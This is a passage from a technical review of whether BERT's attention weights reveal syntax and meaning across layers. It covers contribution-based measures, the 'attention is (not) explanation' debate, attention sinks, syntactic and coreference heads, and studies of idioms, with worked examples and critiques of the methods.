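Even with the right length correction, incoming attention does not measure how a word's own vector changes, because a head computes each token's output using only the attention weights in that token's row. In "dry bush burned", "dry" and "burned" each gave "bush" a weight of 0.67. If both weights rose to 0.90, incoming attention to "bush" would rise from 1.34 to 1.80, but the head's output for "bush" would still be (0.76, 0.33).

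A peak in incoming attention to "bush" at layer 6 would add more information from "bush" to the vectors of "dry" and "burned", which could affect "bush" itself in layer 7 at the earliest. The peak therefore cannot explain a gap between two "bush" vectors that is already present in the output of layer 6. Incoming attention is better suited to testing whether the rest of the sentence takes information from the idiom's words.

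### Large weights on short vectors

A large weight on a short value vector adds little to the output. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore measured the contribution of token j to token i as

|αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)| = αᵢⱼ |f(xⱼ)|, with f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)W_O.

Here αᵢⱼ is the weight that token i gives to token j, and xⱼ is token j's vector as it enters the layer. The part in brackets is token j's value vector, and W_O is the matrix that maps the head's output back to 768 numbers. The table shows a made-up example for the row of "bush" in one head.

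| Token | Attention weight | Length of f(x) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| [SEP] | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| "beat" | 0.25 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| "around" | 0.15 | 3.0 | 0.45 |

In a heat map of the weights, [SEP] would stand out. By contribution, "beat" matters more than three times as much.

BERT-base behaves much like this example. On 992 Wikipedia texts, the weight on [SEP] and the length of its transformed vector had a rank correlation of −0.69, so [SEP] tended to have shorter vectors in heads that gave it larger weights. The correlation was −0.34 for [CLS], −0.25 for commas and full stops, and close to zero for other tokens. Once Kobayashi and colleagues took the lengths into account, [SEP] contributed little, which supports the idea that attending to it is a way to do nothing.

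More frequent words had shorter transformed vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75 between length and frequency rank), but frequency was almost unrelated to the attention weights. A raw attention curve can therefore overstate what "the" contributes compared with a rarer word such as "bush".

The formula also shows a problem with averaging the weights across heads. Suppose two heads both give "beat" a weight of 0.5, but one turns its vector into (2, 0) and the other into (−2, 0). The average weight is 0.5, but the two contributions cancel. Kobayashi and colleagues avoid this by adding the weighted vectors of all heads before taking the length of the sum.

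Their 2021 study extended the measure to the residual connection and the normalisation step, using the mixing ratio

r = |part from other tokens| / (|part from other tokens| + |part from the token itself|).

The average ratio in BERT-base was still 85.2% when only the lengths of the weighted vectors were considered. Adding the residual connection made by far the largest difference, lowering the ratio to 22.3%, and normalisation lowered it further to 18.8%.

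The ratio was also generally higher in the earlier layers, so a given attention weight may change a word's vector less near the top of the network. Masked words were an exception, with a ratio of 19–30% in the middle and later layers, compared with 15–20% for tokens overall, presumably because BERT needs the context to fill them in. An attention curve for a masked "bush" would therefore be a poor guide to how much context a visible "bush" takes in.

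### Whether attention explains predictions

A dispute that began in 2019 also concerns how well attention weights reflect their effect on a model's output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether the words with the largest weights are the ones responsible for a model's prediction. They mainly used recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and then combined the word vectors with a single set of attention weights. The tasks included judging film reviews and answering questions.

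Jain and Wallace first compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. One was how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in the input word, and the other was how much the prediction changes when the word is removed. On long film reviews, the rank correlations with attention were about 0.37 and 0.30, where 1 would mean identical rankings. In a simpler model that processed each word separately before the attention step, the first correlation was about 0.65. They suspect that the recurrent network in the original model lowered the correlations, because it mixes information from other words into each word's vector before the attention step. BERT's layers mix information between words repeatedly, so the same concern applies to the attention maps of its later layers.

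Next, they shuffled the weights among the words. The prediction often hardly changed, even when one word had originally received most of the attention. They also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost the same. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", yet the model was equally sure that the review was negative. Changing the weights did change the prediction in some cases, such as when the model identified patients as diabetic from their medical notes, probably because a few words were decisive.

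Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected in *Attention is not not Explanation* that this search chose new attention weights for each text separately and left the rest of the model unchanged, whereas a real model uses the same parameters to produce the weights for every text. They also argued that attention can be one explanation without being the only one.

Their first test replaced the learned weights with equal ones. On one set of news articles, the F1 score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, and they concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On the diabetes task, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They also trained the same model with eight random seeds to see how much the weights vary by chance. For patients without diabetes, the weights differed considerably between seeds, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for these patients less surprising.

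Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole models to imitate the original predictions while using different attention weights. This worked, though the weights could not differ as much as in the earlier search. Finally, they tested whether the weights were useful elsewhere by giving them to a simple network that saw each word without its context. The table shows that network's F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
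|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| The simple network's own | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Imitating model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original model's weights helped the simple network more than the weights the network learned itself. On both sets of film reviews, the imitating model's weights worked worse than equal weights. The original weights therefore contain information about which words matter, even though other weights can lead to the same prediction. The exception is Anaemia, where the imitating model's weights had stayed closer to the originals.

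The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Both found that very different attention weights can support the same prediction, and Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that this should caution anyone looking for a single true explanation. Whether attention counts as an explanation depends largely on whether an explanation has to be faithful, meaning that it describes how the model actually reached its output, or only plausible to a human reader.

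Neither study tested BERT. Clark and colleagues also replied that they aimed to find out what a model has learned rather than why it made a prediction. Checking a finding about vectors raises a third question, what changed a word's vector, and attention weights enter that calculation directly. The experiments are still relevant because they show how much the weights can change without much effect later in the model.

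### Attention sinks and recent work

*There is More to Attention* (2025), a paper on image models, describes the dispute as ongoing and tries to improve attention maps rather than abandon them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* repeats the objection that different sets of attention weights can produce the same model output.

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that nobody can establish causes from attention patterns without changing something in the model. It cites early experiments in which researchers removed heads and found that those with large weights on neighbouring words were among the least important. Heads that attended to rare words had lower average weights but were essential for unusual inputs.

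Many recent studies examine attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of attention but carry little information. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies and includes BERT's [CLS] and [SEP] among the examples. A common explanation, which Clark and colleagues suggested for [SEP], is that attention weights have to sum to 1, so unneeded attention must go somewhere.

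Under one definition in the survey, a token is a sink if its column total is more than τ times the average, with 1,000 given as an example of τ. The average column total is always 1, and no column in a text of n tokens can add up to more than n, so only a text of more than 1,000 tokens could contain a sink at that threshold. In the 128-token texts of Clark and colleagues, two [SEP] tokens that share half the attention have column totals of about 32 each, so a study of BERT needs a much lower threshold.

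Sinks could also distort the middle of a layer profile. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) examined 11 model families and found weaker sinks that arise mainly in the middle layers and last for varying numbers of layers. If BERT has them too, a rise in incoming attention around layer 6 could come from a sink rather than from syntax. But results from other models may not transfer to BERT. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) concludes that sinks arise through different mechanisms in different designs.

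Masked diffusion language models are the closest recent relatives of BERT in this research. They also fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, but over many steps. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that their sinks move or disappear between steps, and that blocking attention to the strongest ones does little harm. In models that read from left to right, removing sinks can severely reduce performance. The result for diffusion models fits the small effect that Clark and colleagues estimated for [SEP] in BERT, and suggests that filtering out special tokens discards little that BERT uses. A direct test would be to block attention to [SEP] in BERT and measure how far the vector for "bush" moves.

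## Whether attention shows syntax and meaning at the same depths

If BERT handles syntax in its middle layers and meaning higher up, heads that link words by grammar should be most common in the middle layers, and heads that link words by meaning should come later. Researchers can check this by comparing attention weights directly with annotated text. This avoids training a probing classifier, which could learn the task itself. But researchers have to choose among 144 heads, so the best head's score will be partly due to luck.

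### Scoring a head as a parser

To score a head on direct objects, Clark and colleagues found which other word received the most attention from each object in a corpus of newspaper text. They then counted how often that word was the object's verb, which is its parent in the dependency tree. They also ran the test from verbs to objects, and they ignored [CLS] and [SEP].

Position alone gives many right answers, since a determiner often stands just before its noun. The baseline therefore always picks the word at one fixed distance, whichever distance works best for the relation. These are some of the results for BERT-base:

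| Relation | Layer of best head | Accuracy (%) | Fixed-distance baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | 8 | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object and verb | 8 | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Passive auxiliary and verb | 4 | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Possessive and noun | 7 | 80.5 | 47.7 |
| Preposition and its object | 9 | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Adjective and noun | 4 | 75.6 | 68.3 |
| Noun modifying a noun | 4 | 70.4 | 70.2 |
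| Subject and verb | 8 | 58.5 | 45.5 |

For all 14 relations that Clark and colleagues list, the best head is in layers 4 to 9, which roughly matches the depth at which probes detect syntax best. Some of the leads over the baseline are too small to mean much, such as the 0.2 points for nouns that modify nouns. The result for subjects is also modest, although subject-verb agreement is a standard test of syntax in vectors.

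In nearly all of these relations, the dependent word attends to its parent, so content passes from the parent to the dependent. The exception is the object of a preposition, where the preposition, its parent, attends to the object. In "beat around the bush", the layer-9 head would carry content from "bush" into "around".

A relation can also be split between heads at different depths. *Universal Dependencies According to BERT* (Limisiewicz, Rosa and Mareček, 2020) reports a head in BERT-base that linked adjectives to nouns up to two positions away. Another head, four layers higher, covered longer distances, as in "a stable, green economy". For objects, the lower head covered the longer links. A table of best heads gives only one layer for each relation, so it doesn't show this spread.

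### From single links to whole trees

No single attention head in BERT-base parses whole sentences well. The best one identified the correct syntactic parent for 34.5% of words, compared with 26.3% for always choosing the next word.

Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, ran similar tests on BERT-large, which has 384 heads. They first scored single relations, ignoring the direction of each link. The best head for objects reached 86.4%, compared with 40.5% for the positional baseline. In a version of BERT-large with random weights, the best head for any of the 15 relations they list scored only 11% to 22%. The random network scored far below the trained one on this test, so these attention patterns must come from training.

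Htut and colleagues then used each head's attention weights to build a tree for the whole sentence, choosing the links that joined all the words with the largest total weight. The trees from the best heads were only slightly better than a baseline that linked neighbouring words in a chain, even though the algorithm was given the correct top word of each sentence and the baseline was not. They concluded that some BERT heads specialise in particular relations, but no single head captures the structure of whole sentences.

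Combining heads works better than using one for each relation and direction. When Limisiewicz and colleagues averaged up to four, chosen using 1,000 parsed sentences, the share of correct parents rose from 37.4% to 52.0%. The chain baseline scored 35.5%. The final set had 48 different heads, a third of those in the model.

Clark and colleagues trained a probe to weight all 144 heads at once. The probability that word i is the parent of word j is

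p(i | j) ∝ exp(Σₖ (wₖ αᵏᵢⱼ + uₖ αᵏⱼᵢ)),

where αᵏᵢⱼ is the attention that word i gives word j in head k. The probe learns just two weights per head, w and u, one for each direction of attention. A second version lets these weights depend on the two words, using word vectors that ignore context. The table shows how often each method found the right parent.

| Input to the parser | Correct parents (%) |
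|---|---|
| Next word only | 26 |
| Attention from random layers, plus word vectors | 30 |
| Word vectors and distances, without BERT | 58 |
| BERT's attention | 61 |
| BERT's attention, plus word vectors | 77 |

BERT's attention alone was three points better than a parser without BERT that used the words and the distances between them. The gap between 30% with untrained layers and 77% with trained layers is more impressive, because those two probes differ in no other way. Clark and colleagues compared the 77% with the 80% from Hewitt and Manning's structural probe and suggested that BERT's vectors contain little syntax beyond what its attention contains. The two scores are only roughly comparable, since the structural probe used a single layer and ignored the direction of links. The attention probe uses every layer at once, so its score doesn't show which layers contain syntax.

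### Syntactic attention across layers

To get a curve by layer, Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, measured dependency alignment, the share of attention that falls on pairs of linked words:

alignment = attention between linked words / all attention.

In "dry bush burned", the links join "dry" to "bush" and "bush" to "burned". In the earlier attention table, the four cells for these pairs hold 0.67, 0.67, 0.09 and 0.67, a total of 2.10. All nine cells add up to 3, so the alignment is 2.10/3, or 0.70. An even spread of attention would give 4/9, or 0.44.

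Vig and Belinkov computed alignment for 10,000 Wikipedia sentences in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and reads from left to right. They excluded attention to the first token, which received 57% of all attention. Alignment was strongest in the middle layers. Limisiewicz and Mareček plot these results in their survey, with a peak of about 22% around layers 4 and 5. They also plot the accuracy of trees built from BERT's attention heads, which peaks in the middle layers too.

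The survey rescales each curve so that its best layer equals 1. This makes the shapes comparable, but it also makes a method that barely works look as strong as one that works well. The attention curves fall off more steeply towards the first and last layers than the curves from trained probes. One would expect this, since vectors, unlike attention weights, accumulate information over layers.

A head can have high alignment without following syntax. The best-aligned head in GPT-2 just attended to the previous word. Its alignment was 0.42 because neighbouring words in the corpus had a 42% chance of being syntactically linked. An alignment curve therefore needs a comparison with heads that track position alone.

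### Distractors and the confusion score

Lin, Tan and Frank (2019), in *Open Sesame*, used sentences with a distractor between subject and verb, like "dog" in "the cat near the dog does sleep". They averaged BERT-base's attention over all heads in a layer and computed

confusion = −log₂(attention to the subject / attention to all the candidate nouns),

where both amounts are attention from the verb and include the whole noun phrase. If the verb gives "the cat" 0.06 and "the dog" 0.02, the subject's share is 0.75 and the score is 0.42. A score of 0 means that the distractor gets nothing. Equal attention gives 1 with two nouns and about 1.6 with three.

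Lin and colleagues generated 10,000 sentences of each type and averaged the scores over all layers:

| Example | Mean confusion |
|---|---|
| the cat near the dog does sleep | 0.97 |
| the cat near the dogs does sleep | 0.93 |
| the cat that can comfort the dog does sleep | 0.85 |
| the cat that can comfort the dogs does sleep | 0.81 |

The scores follow the pattern expected from syntax. Distractors cause less confusion when they differ from the subject in number or are inside a relative clause. Distractors in relative clauses also disrupt human readers less. But the scores are all close to 1, and even 0.81 corresponds to a subject share of only 57%. Results for words like "himself" were similar, with scores of 0.89 to 1.01 for one distractor and 1.39 to 1.57 for two. Rogers and colleagues read the study as evidence that attention weights are weak indicators of these relations.

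In a linear regression on the agreement sentences, confusion fell by 0.06 per layer, from about 1.3 at the first layer to between 0.6 and 0.7 at the last. The subject's share of the attention rose from roughly 40% to a little under two-thirds, so attention went from favouring the nearer noun to favouring the subject. Confusion rose only at layer 4, where probes on the vectors also started to recover a word's position in the sentence less accurately. Lin and colleagues left open whether the two changes were connected.

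This profile differs from those of the best heads and the alignment curve, which both peak in the middle layers. A straight line can't show such a peak, but the measures may also really differ. The confusion score depends only on how attention is divided among the nouns, so a verb that gives them 0.003 and 0.001 gets the same score as one that gives them 0.3 and 0.1. A late layer could therefore do well while giving the nouns almost no attention. Averaging over heads also dilutes the effect of any specialist head.

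### Whether BERT needs its syntactic heads

*LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (2025), an overview of language models, describes specialist attention heads as well documented. It is less clear whether models depend on them.

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) followed BERT-base through training. Syntactic heads emerged abruptly, and soon afterwards the model improved sharply on BLiMP, which uses sentence pairs to test grammatical ability. They then trained models with a penalty on attention between syntactically linked words. When the penalty stayed on throughout training, the sharp improvement in grammatical ability did not occur.

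This is good evidence that BERT needs such attention to learn grammar, though more of it isn't always better. Models rewarded for syntactic attention learned faster at first but ended up worse. Across ordinary training runs with different random seeds, the amount of syntactic attention did not correlate with ability. The penalty may also have done damage beyond grammar, because syntactically linked words are often neighbours and attending to neighbours helps a model in other ways.

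In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) tested four heads in a fully trained model, GPT-2 small, that attend from verbs to their subjects. They forced these heads to attend only to the distractor, "bed", in sentences like "The flower by the bed is". They then compared the probabilities of two possible next words, "blooming", which suits the flower, and "made", which suits the bed. On their scale, 1 means the model predicts as if "flower" were the only noun, and 0 means it predicts as if "bed" were.

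The average fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so GPT-2 still mostly treated the flower as the subject. Timkey and Linzen also intervened on random sets of four other heads. The subject heads did not have a significantly larger effect than the random ones on this measure, but they did on a second measure, which used the probabilities of all possible next words. One possible explanation is that other parts of the network carry the same information. The test covered 48 sentences with one structure, and GPT-2 reads text differently from BERT, so BERT's object and determiner heads may matter more or less than GPT-2's subject heads.

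The middle layers may not be special for syntax in newer models either. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) searched the attention and feed-forward outputs of several large language models for units that respond to syntax, and found few in the middle layers. Agreement mainly involved feed-forward units, while attention units were more involved in relations that often span longer distances, such as the link between "himself" and the noun it refers to. An attention curve could therefore miss part of a model's grammar at any layer.

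### Heads that follow meaning

Coreference came last in the order found by probes, so if attention follows the same order, it should link expressions for the same thing near the top of BERT. Clark and colleagues found their best coreference head in layer 5, lower than the best heads for subjects, objects and determiners. In that head, the main word of an expression gave the most attention to the main word of an earlier expression for the same thing 65% of the time. Choosing the nearest candidate was right 27% of the time, choosing the nearest one with the same main word 52%, and using a system of hand-written rules 69%.

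The baseline's 52% suggests that repeated words account for much of the task, and matching these doesn't require much understanding. But the head also beat the baseline on pronouns, by 64% to 47%. One head's accuracy isn't enough to show that BERT resolves coreference in layer 5, since higher layers may refine the result. It does contradict the simple view that attention reflects meaning only in layers above those that reflect syntax.

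Kovaleva and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, looked for attention heads that follow FrameNet's semantic frames, which link a word such as "sell" to roles like buyer and goods. They selected 473 short sentences in which the linked words were at least two tokens apart, so that heads would not score well just by attending to neighbouring words. For each of BERT-base's 144 heads, they took the largest attention weight between the words in an annotated link and averaged these weights over the sentences.

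Two heads stood out, with averages of 0.201 and 0.209. In "He was becoming agitated", both gave "he" a high weight when updating "agitated". Kovaleva and colleagues called this limited evidence. They noted that both averages exceeded the 99th percentile for all heads, but if that percentile comes from the 144 averages, the top two will normally exceed it whatever the data. "He" is also the grammatical subject, so the heads may be following syntax. Two heads are also too few to show how meaning is distributed across layers.

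Kovaleva and colleagues then disabled heads in versions of BERT that they had fine-tuned (trained further) on tasks such as recognising paraphrases. They disabled a head by setting all its attention weights to 1/L, where L is the number of tokens, so that it attended equally to every token. Disabling either frame head did not lower accuracy on any task. Disabling some other heads raised accuracy by up to 1.2 points, and disabling the whole first layer raised it by 3.2 points on one inference task.

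The frame heads are therefore unnecessary for those tasks, though the tasks may not require frame relations, or other heads may supply the same information. The gains also show that a prominent attention pattern can be useless or even harmful for a task.

Attention in GPT-2 gives slightly more support to the idea that meaning is captured near the top layers. Vig and Belinkov found that the five heads most focused on proper nouns were all in the last three layers, while those most focused on determiners were all in the first four. They suggest that recognising names needs the wider context available in deep layers. But probes could label many names from BERT's early layers, so this pattern may not hold in BERT.

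### Idioms and irregular phrases in six languages

*Attention on Multiword Expressions* (Zaitova, Hirak and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to the "bush" example. It compares two kinds of fixed phrase. Idioms, such as "spill the beans", have a meaning that doesn't follow from their words. Microsyntactic units, such as "all the same", have irregular grammar. If attention followed the usual account of depth, microsyntactic units should attract it in the lower layers and idioms in the higher layers.

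Zaitova and colleagues used six 24-layer models with BERT's design, one each for English (BERT-large), German, Dutch, Polish, Russian and Ukrainian. They tested about 227 idioms per language, each in a sentence, and 227 irregular phrases in each of the three Slavic languages. For each layer, they averaged attention across the heads and measured the attention from the other tokens in the sentence to the phrase.

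They also fine-tuned each model separately on four tasks. The two syntactic tasks were labelling grammatical relations and labelling parts of speech. They treated the other two, finding named entities and classifying a sentence's topic, as semantic. The table lists the three layers with the most attention to the phrases, highest first.

| Phrases | Before fine-tuning | Grammatical relations | Parts of speech | Named entities | Topic |
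|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English idioms | 1, 4, 5 | 1, 5, 4 | 1, 11, 4 | 1, 5, 6 | 1, 4, 5 |
| German idioms | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 5 | 3, 6, 2 | 3, 1, 2 |
| Dutch idioms | 12, 3, 7 | 5, 3, 6 | 12, 7, 3 | 12, 7, 6 | 3, 7, 5 |
| Polish idioms | 3, 2, 5 | 3, 2, 5 | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 5 | 3, 2, 5 |
| Russian idioms | 1, 2, 10 | 1, 3, 2 | 1, 2, 9 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 9, 2 |
| Ukrainian idioms | 4, 6, 5 | 1, 11, 12 | 1, 2, 12 | 1, 2, 12 | 7, 5, 4 |
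| Polish irregular phrases | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Russian irregular phrases | 2, 4, 3 | 2, 3, 5 | 11, 2, 12 | 2, 3, 6 | 2, 4, 3 |
| Ukrainian irregular phrases | 3, 2, 12 | 3, 2, 12 | 3, 2, 12 | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |

The table includes no layers from the upper half of the network (13 to 24). In English BERT before fine-tuning, attention to idioms was highest in layers 1, 4 and 5 of 24, roughly equivalent to the first three layers of BERT-base. This doesn't fit the idea that idioms should attract attention in the upper layers because they are a matter of meaning.

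The two kinds of phrase also don't clearly differ in depth. In the three Slavic models before fine-tuning, the layers listed for idioms average 4.2 and those for irregular phrases average 3.6. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is less than one layer out of 24.

Zaitova and colleagues describe a more consistent pattern in their text than their table shows. They write that idioms typically attract more attention in higher layers, which fits the table only if "higher" means layers 4 to 12. They also write that attention to irregular phrases peaks at layers 3 and 4 in every model and language, but in the table the Russian peak is at layer 2, or at layer 11 after training on parts of speech.

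Attention to idioms may peak in the early layers because special tokens take a large share of attention in the middle layers, leaving less for words. The study doesn't describe filtering out these tokens. It also had no ordinary phrases of the same length as a control, so attention to "from A to Z" might be highest in layer 1 simply because attention to any four words is. The study measured incoming attention, which doesn't track changes in the idiom's own vectors.

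### What fine-tuning changes

Zaitova and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning significantly changes attention to fixed phrases. In their summary, fine-tuning on semantic tasks spreads attention to idioms more evenly across layers, and fine-tuning on syntactic tasks raises attention to irregular phrases in the lower layers.

The table gives little support for this. The top layer stayed the same in 29 of the 36 comparisons between a fine-tuned model and its original, and topic classification left the English ranking unchanged. The clearest change for irregular phrases contradicts the summary, since training on parts of speech moved the Russian peak up from layer 2 to layer 11. A ranking of three layers can miss a change in the overall spread, but the study also describes its curves inconsistently. It reports higher peaks after both kinds of fine-tuning and infers better concentration on the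 phrases, but elsewhere it reports lower attention across most layers in Russian and infers reduced sensitivity. Both observations can be true of one curve, but the two interpretations conflict.

Two earlier studies also found little sign that the type of task reshapes attention. Htut and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large on judging whether sentences are grammatical and, separately, on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The grammar task hardly changed how well the heads matched syntax. The inference task, which is about meaning, improved how well they matched links between clauses. For clauses that act as subjects, accuracy rose from 48.1% to 63.0%, but every score they give for this relation is a multiple of 1/27, so the gain probably comes from four examples.

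Kovaleva and colleagues compared the attention maps of BERT-base before and after fine-tuning on seven tasks, mostly about meaning. In six of them, the last two layers changed most. This may not show that meaning is concentrated in the top layers, because the layers closest to the output would probably change most whatever the new task was.

### How far attention supports the order

Attention and word vectors show syntax at roughly the same depths. The best heads for individual relations are in layers 4 to 9 of BERT-base, and they don't appear when the weights are random. This agreement is partly expected, because each layer calculates its attention weights from the vectors it receives. Hewitt and Manning's probe recovered syntax trees best from the vectors of layer 7, which are the input to the object and determiner heads in layer 8. These heads may therefore use structure that BERT has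 already built. Lin and colleagues' result suggests that attention may become more sensitive to syntax beyond the middle layers.

Attention doesn't support the idea that BERT handles meaning in later layers than syntax. The coreference head is in an earlier layer than most of the best syntactic heads, the frame heads may be following grammar, and idioms get the most attention in the lower half of the network. But none of these studies shows that BERT lacks a late stage for meaning. A peak in attention around "bush" at layer 7 would fit a syntactic explanation, but the lack of a peak at layer 11 wouldn't be evidence against a semantic one.

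## Idioms: a similarity finding checked in attention

Tian, James and Son, who wrote the "bush" sentences, ran the whole check on one dataset. In *How Are Idioms Processed Inside Transformer Language Models?*, they compared the vectors of idiomatic and literal sentences at every layer, then tested whether attention differed too. They took 838 common English idioms from an existing collection and wrote four sentences for each. For "under the weather", these were:

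- With the idiom: "I'm feeling under the weather today."
- A paraphrase: "I'm feeling unwell today."
- A literal sentence with the key word: "Today's weather is nice."
- A second literal sentence: "The weather is meant to change at 10am today."

The models were BERT-base, multilingual BERT and DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT with six layers.

### The three experiments

The first experiment compared whole sentences. Tian and colleagues joined all the token vectors of each sentence into one vector, then computed the cosine between each idiom sentence and its paraphrase. As a baseline, they paired each idiom sentence with a random paraphrase from the dataset. They also ranked all the paraphrases by their similarity to each idiom sentence and recorded the rank of the correct one.

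The second experiment looked at a single word, such as "weather". At each layer, Tian and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the word's vectors in the idiom and in a literal sentence, and compared it with the similarity between its vectors in the two literal sentences.

For the third experiment, they averaged the attention that all the other tokens gave to this word, in the idiom sentence and in a literal one. They expected idioms to show less of it, because some linguists hold that people process an idiom as a single unit. BERT gave these results:

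| Comparison | Difference | Trend with depth |
|---|---|---|
| Idiom sentence and its paraphrase, against a random paraphrase | More similar at every layer | t-values grow; ranking is best at layer 10 |
| Word in idiom and literal sentence, against two literal sentences | Less similar at every layer | Gap and t-values grow |
| Attention to the word in an idiom, against a literal sentence | Lower at every layer | No pattern in t-values |

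All these differences were statistically significant at every layer in all three models. The ranking was best at layer 9 in multilingual BERT and at layer 5 of 6 in DistilBERT.

Tian and colleagues concluded that the deeper layers of BERT capture the meaning of idioms, and their abstract describes attention as "playing a critical role". The attention results confirm that BERT treats a word differently inside an idiom, but they show no sign that the difference grows with depth. In the other two models, the t-values for attention even shrank in the last two layers, while those for the word vectors grew in the deeper layers. Zaitova and colleagues, who measured attention in the same direction, found that idioms received the most attention in the lower half of the network.

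The t-values are also an imperfect measure of how the gap changes across layers. A t-value is the average gap divided by its standard error, so it depends on how much the idioms vary as well as on the size of the gap. With 838 idioms, an average gap of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.20 give a t-value of 7.2, while a smaller gap of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.10 give 11.6. For BERT's word vectors, the cosines themselves also move apart with depth, so the evidence for growth doesn't come from t-values alone. For attention, the raw gap could still have a trend across layers.

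### Differences between the sentences

Tian and colleagues don't report matching their sentences for length, although the mean attention a word receives falls as a sentence gets longer. The published examples don't show the direction of any resulting bias. The sentence with "under the weather" has six words, and its literal partners have four and nine. "Don't beat around the bush" is shorter than both of its literal partners.

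Grammar is another uncontrolled difference. "Weather" is the subject of both literal sentences, but in the idiom it follows a preposition. Its two literal vectors could therefore be more alike even in a model that had never been trained on the idiom. However, the baseline of two literal uses controls for the general fall in similarity with depth, and partly for anisotropy, since both effects influence both curves.

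The attention average also combines the idiom's own words with the rest of the sentence. BERT splits "Don't beat around the bush." into ten tokens, counting [CLS], [SEP] and the full stop. Of the nine tokens other than "bush", three belong to the idiom ("beat", "around" and "the"). Suppose that in "Don't walk around the bush." the tokens in those three positions each give "bush" a weight of 0.10, and the other six each give it 0.08. Suppose also that in the idiom the three weights rise to 0.13 and the six fall to 0.05. The average would then fall from 0.087 to 0.077, even though attention to "bush" from within the idiom had risen. A test of the single-unit theory therefore has to average the two groups separately.

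Even a well-controlled drop in incoming attention wouldn't explain the second experiment, because the relevant measure for a word's own vector is its outgoing attention, which Tian and colleagues didn't compute.

### Comparing sentences position by position

The first experiment has a problem of its own. When a researcher joins token vectors end to end, the cosine compares the two sentences one position at a time:

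cos(u, v) = Σₚ (uₚ · vₚ) / (|u| |v|),

where u and v are the joined vectors, and uₚ and vₚ are the token vectors at position p. To make the lengths equal, Tian and colleagues filled up the shorter sentence with padding tokens. Assuming that BERT keeps "unwell" as one token, the example lines up like this from the fifth position on:

| Position | Idiom sentence | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | feeling | feeling |
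| 6 | under | unwell |
| 7 | the | today |
| 8 | weather | . |
| 9 | today | [SEP] |
| 10 | . | padding |
| 11 | [SEP] | padding |

Both sentences contain "today", but the calculation never compares one "today" with the other. In an extreme case, one sentence has the token vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another has the same two in reverse order. The joined vectors are (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0), whose cosine is 0. Averaging each sentence's vectors instead gives (0.5, 0.5) for both, and the cosine is 1.

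Shared words in the same position raise the score. The idiom sentence and its paraphrase both begin with "I'm feeling", while a random paraphrase usually begins differently. This overlap could explain why the true pairs were more similar even in the lowest layers, and it would also raise their ranking. "I'm feeling hungry today" would be a stricter control because it has the same overlap but a different meaning.

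Position also affects the token vectors themselves. *Using Paraphrases to Study Properties of Contextual Embeddings* (Burdick, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea, 2022) compared 2,181 words that appeared in both halves of a paraphrase pair. The further a word moved between the two phrases, the less similar its two vectors tended to be in BERT's last layer (a rank correlation of −0.29). For "action" in "plans of action for the implementation" and "action plan for the implementation", the cosine similarity was only 0.28. The grammatical role of "action" also changes between these phrases, so position may not be the whole cause.

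Two other studies have similar findings. Mickus, Paperno and colleagues (2019), in *What do you mean, BERT?*, found that the position of a word's sentence in the input affects the word's vector and distorts similarities. *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (2020) linked position to some of BERT's unusually large vector coordinates, which can dominate cosine similarity.

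Burdick and colleagues represented each phrase by the average of its token vectors, which avoids the misalignment. They also found that later layers give more similar vectors to phrases that match in meaning. They hadn't chosen phrases because they contained idioms, so similarity may rise with depth for paraphrases in general. Tian and colleagues would have needed pairs of literal paraphrases to show that idioms are special in this respect.

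A more recent method combines pooled vectors with a change to the input. Mi, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Idiomaticity Decomposability Hypothesis*, pooled each sentence's token vectors into one and compared sentences such as "How have you weathered the storm?" with paraphrases. They then masked one word of the idiom at a time and computed

Δⱼ = |S − Sⱼ|,

where S is the original similarity to the paraphrase and Sⱼ is the similarity with word j masked. If S is 0.80 and masking "storm" lowers it to 0.72, "storm" contributes 0.08. A rise to 0.88 would count as the same contribution, because Mi and colleagues use absolute values to stop positive and negative effects from cancelling.

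They combined these contributions into a score for how far an idiom's meaning divides among its words. In "spill the beans", for example, "spill" can correspond to revealing and "beans" to secrets. The scores correlated only weakly with human ratings. Masking shows which words matter to the sentence's vector, but it doesn't separate the role of attention from the role of the feed-forward steps.

### Four possible results

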